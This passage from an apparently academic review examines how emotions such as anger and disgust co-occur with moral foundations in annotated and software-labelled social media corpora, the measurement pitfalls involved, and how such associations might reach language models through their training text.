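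A post can also clearly condemn something without making its moral foundation clear. Hoover and colleagues discuss a message that calls everything happening with abortion "reprehensible". They would label it cheating if the writer were a secular liberal, assuming a concern about women's rights, but might label it degradation if the writer were a conservative Christian. The guide advises against guessing at intentions, but some guessing is hard to avoid with a short tweet. Liberal students who cared little about purity may have labelled such messages as cheating more often than other readers would.

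Hoover and colleagues deliberately collected tweets close in meaning to their moral seed words, so the share of tweets with a given label is a poor guide to how common that label is on Twitter. This sampling can also change the strength of an association. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 ordinary tweets express degradation, and that disgust appears in half of these and in 2 per cent of the rest. The lift between disgust and degradation is then about 17. If researchers select tweets until 100 in every 1,000 express degradation, but change nothing else, disgust becomes more common overall and the lift falls to about 7. In practice, selection by seed words probably changes more than this, because it favours tweets that state their moral concern explicitly, and words such as "disgusting" may well be close in meaning to the seed words for degradation.

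Even comparisons between topics in the corpus need caution. Hoover and colleagues report degradation in about 14 per cent of the hurricane tweets (636) and in only 2 to 3 per cent of the All Lives Matter tweets. But *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (Lin, Hoover and colleagues, 2017) had reported purity or degradation in only 159 of 4,191 hurricane tweets, and care or harm in 1,802. In Hoover and colleagues' later table, care and harm together come to at most 969. Some rows in that table's hurricane column may be in the wrong order, in which case the high rate of degradation would be a misprint.

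### The Reddit corpus

Trager and colleagues labelled 16,123 comments from 12 subreddits (Reddit forums). Some are about US politics or the 2017 French presidential election. Others come from forums about everyday life, such as r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask who was in the wrong. To find enough moral language, they again scored comments by their closeness to seed words, and aimed to draw half the labelled comments from the highest-scoring 5 per cent.

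Twenty-seven undergraduates trained as annotators, and five, chosen partly because they agreed well with one another, did most of the work. These five also leaned liberal. At least three annotators labelled each comment, and a label again needed half the votes. Unadjusted kappas were mostly low, as in the Twitter corpus.

The Reddit corpus's labels follow the newer version of the theory, which replaces fairness with equality and proportionality. Unlike the Twitter corpus, the Reddit corpus does not separate virtues from vices, so a comment thanking a stranger for their kindness and one condemning a cruel parent would both count as care. If emotion labels were added to these comments, the same moral label would therefore cover emotions about both good and bad conduct.

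Majority votes produced these totals:

| Label | Comments |
|---|---|
| Care | 2,032 |
| Equality | 1,325 |
| Authority | 1,047 |
| Proportionality | 983 |
| Loyalty | 598 |
| Purity | 323 |
| Thin morality | 2,414 |
| Nonmoral | 10,220 |

The label "thin morality" is for comments that call something right or wrong without indicating a foundation. One of the guide's examples is "What he did was absolutely wrong. Unacceptable!" The writer sounds angry, but readers can't tell whether the man hurt someone, cheated or betrayed a friend. Thin morality was more common than any single foundation, so much online anger may not be linked to an identifiable foundation. Annotators of the Twitter corpus had no such label and had to choose between a foundation and "nonmoral".

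Missing context may explain some of these cases. Annotators saw only the comment, not the post it answered, so they might not have known which moral foundation a verdict such as "you were wrong" rested on, even if everyone in the original discussion knew what the dispute was about.

The labels also varied widely by forum. Care appeared in 31 per cent of comments from r/relationship_advice but only 6 per cent of those from r/worldnews. People who give relationship advice probably also express different emotions from people who discuss the news. Pooling the two forums could therefore produce an association between care and an emotion such as sadness, even if there is none within either forum.

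### Emotions without foundations

The emotion corpora, in turn, lack moral labels. For *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020), 82 people labelled 58,009 Reddit comments with one or more of 27 emotions, or as "neutral". The emotions include anger, disgust, gratitude and remorse, but not contempt. Three annotators read each comment, and two more read it if no two of the first three agreed on any emotion. The annotators, all native English speakers from India, looked for the emotion that the writer expressed. At least two annotators agreed on a label for 94 per cent of the comments, and 83 per cent had just one label.

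Demszky and colleagues used a preliminary model to predict each comment's emotion, then reduced the share of comments with common emotions. They also removed forums with adult content and comments containing offensive or sexual terms. This filtering made sense for a general-purpose dataset, but it probably removed many comments about sex, bodies and contamination, where degradation is most likely to appear.

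Combining GoEmotions with the Reddit corpus would not fill the gap, because their labels belong to different samples of comments. If 20 per cent of comments in one sample are angry and 15 per cent in the other concern cheating, it could be that no angry comment in the wider population concerns cheating, or that every comment about cheating is angry.

A more recent corpus uses Haidt's families of moral emotions. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Outrage Shapes Commitments Beyond Attention*, studied YouTube videos from news channels in South Korea and the United States. They selected 1,500 videos for each country, and three native speakers each assigned every video to one category based on its thumbnail and title: other-condemning, other-praising, other-suffering, self-conscious, neutral or non-moral emotion. Park and colleagues discarded videos without a majority label, which left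 1,276 Korean and 900 American examples. Kappa was 0.75 for the Korean set and 0.53 for the American one, both well above the usual values for foundations.

Part of the reason may be that the categories are broad. Anger, contempt and disgust all count as other-condemning, so annotators did not have to distinguish between them. Even if someone added foundation labels, no one could use the corpus to test whether disgust belongs with degradation and anger with cheating. The titles also come from news organizations, whose editors may choose an emotional tone to attract viewers.

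Park and colleagues used the labelled examples to train software, which they applied to 397,897 videos from 2024. They then compared the estimated emotions with the numbers of views, likes and comments, after accounting for the channel, the video's length and the date. Condemnation went with more of all three in both countries:

| | Views | Likes | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 4% more | 16% more | 73% more |
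| United States | 94% more | 128% more | 204% more |

These figures compare a video the software rates as certainly condemning with one it rates as certainly not condemning, so differences between typical videos would be smaller. By contrast, videos with other-suffering titles, which express compassion, had more views but fewer likes and comments in South Korea, and fewer of all three in the United States. The study is observational, and a scandal might attract comments whatever the title's tone.

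Still, if the pattern is general, comments collected from news videos will include a disproportionate number of reactions to condemnation. This would affect how often anger appears, but not necessarily which foundations it appears with. The videos that scored highest for condemnation included ones about Donald Trump's hush money trial and the murder of a woman by her medical student boyfriend. One involves dishonesty and the other violence, so you could not tell the foundation just from the fact that a title condemns someone.

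Floods and earthquakes were among the topics with the highest scores for other-suffering. These disasters have victims but often no wrongdoer, whereas in many of the experimental scenes somebody had done something wrong. Compassion in the news may therefore have less to do with harm as a vice than those scenes suggest.

### Posts with both kinds of label

Researchers have built moral corpora in several other languages and genres, but most have followed the Twitter corpus in labelling only morality. Zangari, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models*, list 13 datasets with foundation labels. They describe the Twitter, Reddit and Facebook datasets in some detail and mention only moral labels. They also reproduce the theory's table of characteristic emotions, which shows what theorists expect rather than counts from posts.

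Cao, Hu and colleagues applied ten moral categories to 25,671 comments from the Chinese platform Weibo in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024). Stranisci, De Leonardis and colleagues labelled 1,724 Italian tweets about immigration and minorities, paired as tweet and reply, in *The Expression of Moral Values in the Twitter Debate*. They recorded the main foundation, whether the writer stressed a virtue or a violation, and whether the reply attacked or supported the first tweet. An attack may well be angry, but it can also be contemptuous or calm. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), annotators marked moral values, explicit demands and the people or groups involved in texts such as parliamentary debates and letters to newspapers. None of these three schemes appears to include emotion labels.

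The closest match is a set of tweets that annotators labelled for both emotions and moral categories. Guo, He and colleagues (2024) used it to check their software in *The Pulse of Mood Online*. The tweets came from 17 million that they had collected from the Los Angeles area between January and August 2020. They selected tweets by location, not by topic or moral vocabulary, so their collection should be closer to ordinary Twitter than Hoover's.

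They needed the human labels to measure how accurately the software detected each emotion and moral category. They do not appear to have published a table of how often the annotators' emotion and foundation labels coincided, although the labels would allow one. They ran a similar accuracy check on tweets about the 2022 French election.

Even with such a table, a small sample would support only some comparisons. If people labelled 1,000 tweets and 2 per cent concerned purity, as in the Reddit corpus, there would be 20 purity tweets. If disgust appeared in a tenth of all the tweets, it would appear in about two of those 20 by chance, and a few disputed labels could create or remove an association. More common pairs, such as anger and harm, would give firmer results. Guo and colleagues' emotion labels also lack compassion, contempt, gratitude and guilt, so they could not be used to test most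 of the links that the theory proposes.

Larger datasets with both emotion and moral foundation labels exist, but software produced the labels. *E2MoCase* (2024), for example, uses language models to score every paragraph of newspaper reports on high-profile legal cases for emotions and foundations.

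## Emotions and moral foundations measured together by software

Software can label millions of posts for both emotions and foundations, far more than annotators could read. Some researchers count words from lists that assign each word to an emotion or a foundation. Others train a classifier on posts that people have labelled, then use it to label new posts. Both methods make many mistakes, and some of those mistakes create links between emotions and foundations that the writers never expressed.

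### Word lists and classifiers

The NRC Word-Emotion Association Lexicon, or EmoLex, links English words to one or more of eight emotions: anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust. In *Beyond Sentiment*, D'Ignazi, Kalimeri and Beiró (2025) score a tweet for each emotion by the share of its meaningful words linked to that emotion, so a tweet with two anger words among ten meaningful words scores 0.2 for anger.

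The Moral Foundations Dictionary sorts words by foundation in much the same way. D'Ignazi and her co-authors use a later list, MoralStrength, which rates words on each foundation from 1 (vice) to 9 (virtue), with 5 as neutral. They average the ratings of the words in a tweet, so a tweet can be labeled as expressing care or harm, but not both. A tweet that comforts a victim and condemns the attacker might be labeled as neither.

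Researchers in this area often use SpanEmo to classify emotions. Alhuzali and Ananiadou (2021) built it on BERT, an early language model. SpanEmo takes the names of 11 emotions followed by a tweet, and gives each emotion a score. Its training includes a penalty when an emotion that annotators rejected scores close to or above one they chose. The penalty is meant to help the model learn which emotions tend to occur together.

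SpanEmo was trained on tweets labelled for SemEval-2018, a research competition. *#EpiTwitter* (Rao, Sabri and colleagues, 2024) reports that the competition's definition of disgust includes dislike and even disinterest. More than 70 per cent of the English tweets are labelled with two or three emotions. One tweet, about a broken mocha machine at McDonald's, has four: anger, disgust, joy and sadness.

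*A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning* (Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman, 2023) introduced DAMF, a moral foundations classifier trained on the Twitter corpus, two smaller sets of tweets (one about COVID-19, the other by members of Congress) and passages from news articles. Classifiers often do badly on new topics because they rely on quirks of their training data. To reduce this reliance, DAMF has a second component that predicts which dataset a text came from, and training pushes the model towards representations that make this prediction fail. Training also gives extra weight to rare moral labels.

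Researchers usually measure accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of the software's labels that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct labels that the software finds. SpanEmo's average F1 across the emotions was 0.58 on the competition's English test tweets, but it did worse on ordinary tweets. In *Measuring Online Emotional Reactions to Events*, Guo, He and colleagues (2023) had five people label 850 random tweets from Los Angeles. SpanEmo averaged 0.42 on these tweets, against 0.15 for EmoLex. A moral classifier of the DAMF type averaged 0.31, against 0.17 for a method that compares a post's words with those in the Moral Foundations Dictionary.

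*The Pulse of Mood Online*, the longer version of that study, has separate scores for each label:

| Label | Tweets with the label | F1, word list | F1, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 93 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Disgust | 116 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Sadness | 66 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Care | 63 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Harm | 60 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Cheating | 31 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Betrayal | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Subversion | 78 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
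| Degradation | 23 | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The classifiers do better on every label here except care and betrayal, but none of the vices reaches 0.5. The annotators found betrayal in only one tweet, and the classifier missed it. Guo and colleagues report a marked rise in betrayal during the protests over George Floyd's murder, which they interpret as a deep sense of betrayal. The rise may be real, but the test provides no evidence that the classifier can detect betrayal.

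### Words that count twice

Word lists can create a false link in the same way as annotators can, if "disgusting" counts towards both disgust and degradation. Suppose that, leaving that word aside, 100 of 1,000 posts contain a word from the disgust list, 40 contain a word from the degradation list, and 4 contain both. That is exactly the overlap that chance predicts. Another 50 posts call something "disgusting", such as a late train or a referee's decision, and contain no other word from either list. Adding "disgusting" to both lists changes the counts as follows:

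| | Without "disgusting" | With "disgusting" |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 100 | 150 |
| Degradation | 40 | 90 |
| Both | 4 | 54 |
| Both, expected by chance | 4 | 13.5 |
| Lift | 1 | 4 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.40 |

Although none of the 50 writers was concerned with purity, one word produced a stronger association than the one between anger and cheating in the first section's example, where phi was 0.32.

This problem occurs in *Morally Driven and Emotionally Fueled* (2023), a study of 9,542 pro-vaping tweets from August 2019 to March 2020, when American regulators were restricting e-cigarettes. Wu, Wang and colleagues adapted a moral dictionary to the topic, and the words they added to its authority list included "vote", which EmoLex already counts as a word for both anger and sadness.

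Wu and colleagues found authority words in 54 per cent of the tweets, anger words in 59 per cent and sadness words in 58 per cent. The most common hashtag, #WeVapeWeVote, accounted for almost half of all uses of the pro-vaping hashtags they had selected. In their example tweets, "vote" counts as an anger word even when it appears only inside that hashtag. If the moral software treated hashtags the same way, #WeVapeWeVote alone would have been enough to label a tweet with authority, anger and sadness.

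They do not report how often these labels coincided, because they were studying what made people share the tweets. Tweets with more anger words got more retweets, but this association was weaker in tweets with many authority words. Double counting could contribute to that result too. If repeating the word "vote" adds little to a tweet's appeal, that diminishing return may appear as an interaction between anger and authority in a model that counts each "vote" as both.

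Deleting "disgusting" from both lists would bring the lift in the invented example back to 1, but it would also discard posts by people who really were revolted by something filthy, so it could hide part of a genuine link. Researchers who use lists can calculate the association with and without the shared words and publish both figures.

This remedy does not work for classifiers, which have no word list to edit. DAMF was trained partly on the Twitter corpus, whose coding guide gives "disgusting" as an anchor word for degradation. To remove the overlap, researchers would have to hide emotion words from both the people who label foundations and the classifier trained on their labels, and have other people label the emotions. The complaint about the landlord in the first section would still be recognizable as describing cheating without its emotion words. Asking writers what they felt would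 be better still, but it is hardly possible for millions of tweets.

### Trends and group differences

Most studies that use both kinds of software count each label separately, usually by day, and compare the trends without cross-tabulating the labels. Guo, Burghardt and colleagues (2022), in *Emotion Regulation and Dynamics of Moral Concerns During the Early COVID-19 Pandemic*, did this with 27 million American tweets from January to May 2020. They used SpanEmo for emotions and a dictionary-based method for foundations. During March, fear declined while optimism, joy, care and loyalty increased. They write that the positive emotions "co-occurred with rising solidarity", but this means that the trends rose in the same weeks, and the hopeful and loyal tweets could have come from different people.

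They examined fear and expressions of uncertainty more closely, though neither is a moral foundation. The two tended to rise and fall together before the lockdowns (a correlation of 0.42), and 26 per cent of fearful tweets also expressed uncertainty. Calculating a lift would also require the share of all tweets that expressed uncertainty. They do not report an equivalent figure for any pairing of an emotion with a moral foundation.

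Even the ranking of emotions by frequency depended on the tool. SpanEmo ranked anger and disgust highest, while EmoLex, run on a sample of the same tweets, ranked fear and surprise highest.

The Los Angeles study shows how shared trends can mislead. Guo and colleagues traced increases in joy, loyalty and fairness on 20 January 2020 to Martin Luther King Day, increases in betrayal and subversion to Donald Trump's impeachment trial, and an increase in fear to an earthquake. Someone who saw only the daily totals might conclude that fear and betrayal are linked, even though their increases were traced to different events.

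The same thing happened on a larger scale when the pandemic began. Anger, disgust, care and harm all increased across the city. But when Guo and colleagues separated the tweets by topic, anger and disgust were higher in tweets about empty grocery shelves than in tweets directly about the virus, while care and harm appeared mostly in tweets about the virus.

The longer version adds 12 million tweets about abortion and 6 million about the 2022 French presidential election. It lists 48 events across the three collections and the labels that rose at each. Disgust rose at five events and degradation at four, but they rose together only at the George Floyd protests, when 12 of the 21 labels rose. Anger and cheating also rose together only then. Anger rose with authority at four events: the protests, the start of the pandemic, a presidential address and the Supreme Court's decision to overturn Roe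 v. Wade. All four involved governments or courts, which may explain why anger and authority rose together.

Comparisons between groups have a similar weakness. Rao and colleagues compared tweets by 489 public health experts with those of 356 "pseudo-experts" who promoted contrarian views about COVID-19. The pseudo-experts expressed more anger and disgust, and referred more often to harm, cheating, subversion and betrayal. They were much angrier than the health experts about lockdowns, but more joyful and optimistic about unproven treatments such as ivermectin. Rao and colleagues analysed each emotion and each foundation against the topic of the tweet but not against each other, so their results do not show whether the angry tweets were the ones about cheating.

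Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media*, label each tweet for both emotion and moral foundations, but record only whether the emotion is positive or negative. They collected tweets containing words such as "moral" and "immoral", and kept 364,053 in English and 321,290 in Japanese that matched a moral dictionary. English tweets were more often positive for all five foundations, while Japanese tweets were more often negative about loyalty and purity.

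These results do not distinguish anger from disgust. They also merge virtues with vices, so a higher share of positive tweets about care could mean more kindness or fewer accusations of harm. Singh and colleagues needed a different sentiment tool and moral dictionary for each language, so part of the contrast between English and Japanese may come from the tools.

### Both labels on the same text

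Two studies come closer to a table of emotions by foundations. D'Ignazi and her co-authors collected about 135,000 tweets by eight American news outlets, including CNN, Reuters and the *New York Times*, from January 2020 to March 2021. They scored each tweet for eight emotions and ten virtues and vices, then used a technique called non-negative matrix factorization, which looks for a small number of profiles that can be added together to approximate all the scores. Four profiles reproduced about 70 per cent of the variation. These are the weights of the negative labels in the two darker profiles:

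| | Profile 1 | Profile 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.705 | 0.131 |
| Disgust | 0.568 | 0.000 |
| Fear | 0.198 | 1.587 |
| Sadness | 0.031 | 1.940 |
| Harm | 0.177 | 0.101 |
| Cheating | 0.026 | 0.000 |
| Betrayal | 0.033 | 0.010 |
| Subversion | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| Degradation | 0.000 | 0.567 |

Anger and disgust go mainly with harm, and to a lesser extent with subversion. Degradation goes with sadness and fear, and disgust has no weight in that profile. The experiments on disgust and purity would suggest the opposite. The weights are not correlations, and a zero in a profile does not prove that two labels never appeared in the same tweet.

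The pandemic is the most likely explanation. Profile 4 was typical of COVID-19 coverage, and the degradation score jumped when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. D'Ignazi and her co-authors illustrate the profile with the headline "Virus-killing robot zaps airport viruses as pandemic travel picks up". Few readers would find that sad or frightening, but "virus" and "killing" probably appear on several of the lists. News organizations also write differently from ordinary users, so the result may not hold for replies to their tweets.

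*E2MoCase* provides the most direct result, although its texts are news reports. It uses about 97,000 paragraphs from Swiss media on 39 controversial legal cases, translated into English where necessary and labelled with two language models, EmoLLaMA for emotions and MoralBERT for foundations. It then correlates each emotion with each virtue or vice across the paragraphs. Anger and disgust both correlated positively with cheating, betrayal, subversion and degradation.

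This fits the general view better than the specific one, because disgust accompanied several vices and the team does not single out degradation. But anger and disgust were strongly correlated with each other, as were cheating, betrayal and subversion, so the correlations between emotions and vices are not independent findings. If the software tends to assign several vices and both emotions to the same paragraph, each of those emotions will appear linked to each of those vices.

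Care, fairness and purity also had slight positive correlations with anger and disgust. The team suggests that sensational coverage arouses both. MoralBERT may also pick up a paragraph's moral subject without reliably distinguishing virtue from vice, so that it labels a paragraph about a failure to protect children as care as well as harm.

EmoLLaMA was also trained on the SemEval-2018 tweets, so it uses the same broad definition of disgust as SpanEmo. To check the labels, the team trained a new model on them and tested it on text that people had labelled. For disgust, the new model reached an F1 of 0.58 on the SemEval tweets but only 0.10 on news headlines, which are closer to the material in the dataset. A model trained on SemEval's human labels scored only 0.11 on the headlines.

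### Disagreement between labellers

Programs can differ widely when sorting the same posts by moral emotion. In *FUBU-EPSTEIN*, Kreil, Stöber and Schroeder (2026) collected 54 million Twitter posts about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had two programs sort each distinct text into families of moral emotion similar to Haidt's. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose language model working from written definitions, and the other was a smaller classifier built for the task. The two programs chose the same category for 47.7 per cent of 12.1 million texts. Treating the classifier's extra category for non-moral emotion as neutral raised agreement to 59.3 per cent.

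Even the higher figure, 59.3 per cent, is not far above chance. Qwen called 51 per cent of the texts neutral and 47 per cent other-condemning. If the classifier used these two categories about equally often, the programs would agree on roughly 48 per cent of texts by chance, and kappa would be about 0.22. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, since the instructions to Qwen count "moral outrage, blame, or disgust" as other-condemning, so an accusation qualifies even if it shows no emotion.

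The dataset has no foundation labels, but the effect of such noise on a measured link is easy to calculate. Take the first section's example again: 1,000 posts, of which 200 are angry, 150 concern cheating and 75 are both, giving a lift of 2.5. Suppose that software finds 60 per cent of the angry posts and wrongly marks 10 per cent of the others, and does the same for cheating. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, it will mark 200 posts as angry, 175 as cheating and about 46 as both:

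lift = 46.25 / (200 × 175 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3

Phi falls from 0.32, a fairly strong link, to 0.07, almost no link, even though these hypothetical labels are more accurate than the real ones for Los Angeles, with F1 scores of 0.60 for anger and 0.55 for cheating.

When both programs make errors on the same posts, the measured lift can rise instead. For example, capital letters and swearing might lead one program to label a harmless rant as angry and the other to label it as about cheating. If all the false alarms among the 725 posts that are neither angry nor about cheating fall on the same posts, the number with both labels rises to about 112 and the lift to 3.2, above the true value. A measured lift can therefore be too low or too high, and a larger sample does not help because the same errors recur in every batch of posts.

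Guo and colleagues argue that noisy labels are acceptable because daily totals from such software follow people's own reports of their moods. This is reasonable for trends, since a real rise is still visible if the error rate is steady. It does not justify using the labels to count how often an emotion and a foundation appear together, because both labels must be right about the same post. Researchers could estimate the errors from a sample that people have labelled for both emotions and foundations, then correct the counts. The 850 Los Angeles tweets would be a start, but they include only 23 with degradation.

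### Pairs that recur

The most consistent pair is two emotions, anger and disgust. They belong to the same profile in the news tweets, correlate strongly in the legal reports, and rose together at four of the five events where Guo and colleagues detected more anger. If software can barely separate them, it is poorly suited to testing whether each is linked to a different kind of moral violation.

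Of the links between emotions and moral foundations, the one between anger and subversion has the broadest support. It appears in both the news tweets and the legal reports, which were analyzed with entirely different tools, and the two labels also rose and fell together between the rounds of the French election. But all three sources deal largely with politics or the courts, where defiance of authority is a common subject. It is not known whether the link would also appear in posts about families or workplaces.

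Anger is clearly linked with cheating in the legal reports, but only very weakly in the news tweets. The link between disgust and degradation, which has the best experimental support, appears in the legal reports but not in the news tweets, where degradation was linked with fear and sadness because of the pandemic. Both links seem to depend on the topic, the tool or both.

Loyalty tends to occur with positive emotions. In the news tweets, it shares a profile with trust, joy and anticipation. It also rose with joy and optimism early in the pandemic and during the 2022 American midterm elections, although those are only parallel trends. Graham and colleagues associate loyalty with group pride, which could explain the pattern. But the news-tweet profile contains all five virtues, so a general match between good conduct and pleasant feelings would explain the result just as well.

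These studies don't test the link between compassion and harm, which was one of the clearer results among the visitors in Berlin. EmoLex, SpanEmo and EmoLLaMA have no label for compassion, and sadness is a poor substitute because people can be sad about their own troubles.

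## How training text could pass these links to a language model

A language model can learn the link between anger and cheating from tweets only if its training text contains those tweets and training rewards it for reproducing the link. The way developers train models provides this reward. Most companies reveal little about their training text, so it is harder to establish whether it contains the tweets.

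### Why prediction reproduces co-occurrence

Developers train a base model to predict how a text continues. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. Training adjusts the model step by step to lower its average loss.

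Suppose that an accusation of cheating follows an angry opening with probability p, and that the model gives it probability q. The average loss is:

loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The average loss is lowest when q equals p. In the first section's example, 37.5 per cent of the angry posts concerned cheating. A model that assigned 0.375 would have an average loss of 0.66, against 0.74 if it assigned 0.20 and 0.76 if it assigned 0.60, so ignoring or exaggerating the link would increase the loss. The same is true when the model chooses among thousands of words. The average loss is the text's own unpredictability plus a penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that is zero only when the model's probabilities match those of the text.

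Real models only approach this minimum, and they probably come closest for common patterns. For example, a model sees far more examples of anger appearing with cheating than of disgust appearing with degradation.

What a model learns also depends on word order. In the post about the landlord, the accusation comes before "I'm furious", so a model learns from that post how often anger follows cheating, rather than the reverse. An angry tone may also add little to the prediction if the topic already suggests cheating, as with the banking scandal in the first section.

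### Recognising a tweet

Suppose that social media makes up 10 per cent of the training text, that angry passages are equally common everywhere, and that cheating language follows angry language with probability 0.375 in social media and 0.20 elsewhere. A model that could not tell the sources apart would do best to assign the average:

0.10 × 0.375 + 0.90 × 0.20 ≈ 0.22

If angry passages were three times as common in social media as elsewhere, a quarter of them would come from social media, and the average would still be only 0.24.

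A model that recognises tweets can assign a probability of 0.375 in tweets and 0.20 elsewhere. This reduces the average loss on this one prediction only slightly, from 0.524 to 0.517. But hashtags, usernames and informal spelling also help to predict many other words, so training favours a model that can tell a tweet from a news report.

Researchers looking for links from social media should therefore use prompts that resemble posts. If they ask a formally worded question, they might find only the weaker link, 0.20, and conclude that the model never learned the stronger one. He, Guo and colleagues (2024) used post-like prompts with base models in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, with openings such as "In a tweet about [topic], it's said that:".

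The prompts also need calm counterparts. In the first section's example, 75 of the 800 posts without anger, about 9 per cent, concerned cheating, so angry posts were four times as likely to concern it. If the figure for calm passages elsewhere were 5 per cent, the ratio there would also be four. A researcher who compared only the figures for angry text, 0.375 and 0.20, would conclude that the link was stronger in social media, when the difference was in how often people accuse each other of cheating.

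### How much social media is in training text

The clearest evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training text for its models. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes a corpus of about 3 trillion tokens, of which 89 billion, or 2.9 per cent, came from Reddit. The institute's later models have no separate social media source in their main training stage. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists seven sources for OLMo 2, including web pages, academic papers, code and Wikipedia, but not Reddit. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the next model's mix is 76.1 per cent web pages and 13.6 per cent academic documents. None of these papers lists Twitter as a source.

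The web pages used for training can still include posts. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a language model's judgments to train software that sorts pages by format, then applied it to 200 billion tokens of cleaned web text. They also measured how two common quality filters change the mix of formats. FineWeb-Edu selects pages for their educational value, while DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. The table gives percentages of the text.

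| Format | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| User reviews | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| News articles | 9.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| Creative writing | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |

The share of comments and forums varies almost threefold depending on the filter. One reason may be that the reference collection for DCLM-fasttext also includes ELI5, a set of explanations from a Reddit forum.

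In the worked example, this would hardly affect a model that does not distinguish between genres. It would learn a probability of 0.208 if social media made up 4.4 per cent of the text, and 0.222 if it made up 12.4 per cent. A model that distinguishes social media posts from other text could learn 0.375 in either case, provided it had enough examples.

Which posts a filter keeps matters more. Suppose a filter removed half of the first section's 75 posts that were both angry and about cheating, and no others. The chance that an angry post was about cheating would fall from 0.375 to 0.23.

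Several of the filters that Soldaini and colleagues applied to Reddit could have this kind of effect. They dropped comments shorter than 500 characters and opening posts shorter than 400. The complaint about the landlord has about 100 characters, so it would have been removed, as would a tweet of ordinary length. They also removed text that classifiers marked as hateful or sexual, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums, where disgust and degradation may well be common.

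The way Soldaini and colleagues divided up conversations probably matters too. They tried keeping whole threads together, but small test models scored better on benchmarks when every opening post and comment was a separate document. If one person describes a betrayal and another replies "this makes me so angry", the betrayal and the anger end up in different documents. A model trained on these documents can learn only the links that appear within a single message.

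The later models were trained on even less of the original conversation. In *Olmo 3*, Reddit supplied 5.9 per cent of the tokens in a short second stage of training. But the developers chose academically relevant forums and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the posts as multiple-choice questions, which presumably left little of the writers' anger or compassion.

Outsiders mostly cannot tell what text commercial models were trained on. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, assessed such summaries and found problems with access, vagueness and incompleteness. A preliminary search by AIAL, the research group behind the study, found no summary for 46 models, according to its web page *GPAI Training Transparency*.

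### What engagement does to the supply

Social media posts are not a random sample of what people feel, because some kinds of post attract more attention than others. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues found that each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. The Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* repeats this figure and gives "hate", "greed" and "shame" as examples of such words. At that rate, two extra words would be associated with about 44 per cent more retweets (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

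Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) disputed the result, finding that a model based on moral-emotional words predicted sharing no better than a deliberately absurd one based on the letters X, Y and Z. Brady and Jay Van Bavel responded with a replication and a meta-analysis, which again found a positive association overall.

Even if the effect is real, it is little evidence of links between particular emotions and particular moral foundations. A word such as "greed" counts as both moral and emotional, so the finding does not show whether anger goes with cheating more than with harm.

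More retweets also may not add training text, because developers remove duplicates. *Olmo 3* reports that 67 per cent of the web documents left after the first filters were exact copies. Even without this step, the effect would be modest. If every angry post about cheating appeared 20 per cent more often than other posts, the chance that an angry post is about cheating would rise from 0.375 to about 0.42.

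Engagement could have more influence by changing what people write, if they learn that condemnation gets a response. Developers can also use it to decide which posts to keep. Soldaini and colleagues dropped Reddit comments with fewer than three net votes, partly because earlier research had linked low scores to content that provokes emotionally charged exchanges. Retweets may favour angry posts while vote filters remove some of them, so the net effect on a training corpus is hard to predict.

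### Evidence that training text moves a model's views

The idea that models pick up social associations from text is older than chatbots. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it. In 2018, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared embeddings from different decades of the twentieth century and found that the association between occupations and gender tracked women's share of those occupations. This suggests that co-occurrence alone can carry an association into a model, although the researchers compared existing texts rather than altering them.

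In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued the pretraining of existing language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, and gave the models a political questionnaire before and after. The models generally moved towards the politics of the added text, though most of the shifts were small. This is direct evidence that training text can change the views a model expresses. But the partisan text was concentrated at the end of training, unlike forum posts that make up a few per cent of a mixed corpus. The questionnaire also measured political positions, not emotions.

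Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the unaltered training text of three model families. They used software to record whether each document supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as restricting migration or expanding social welfare. They then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting advice websites, collecting 2,160 answers per statement to average out the effects of wording and chance. The balance of opinion in the training text correlated strongly with the balance in the models' answers (0.88 on average).

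The correlations behind that average range from 0.96 for one version of Olmo 3 to 0.66 for Pythia, whose result was not statistically significant. Each correlation is based on only eight policies. The training corpora were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them, so a model's answers would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

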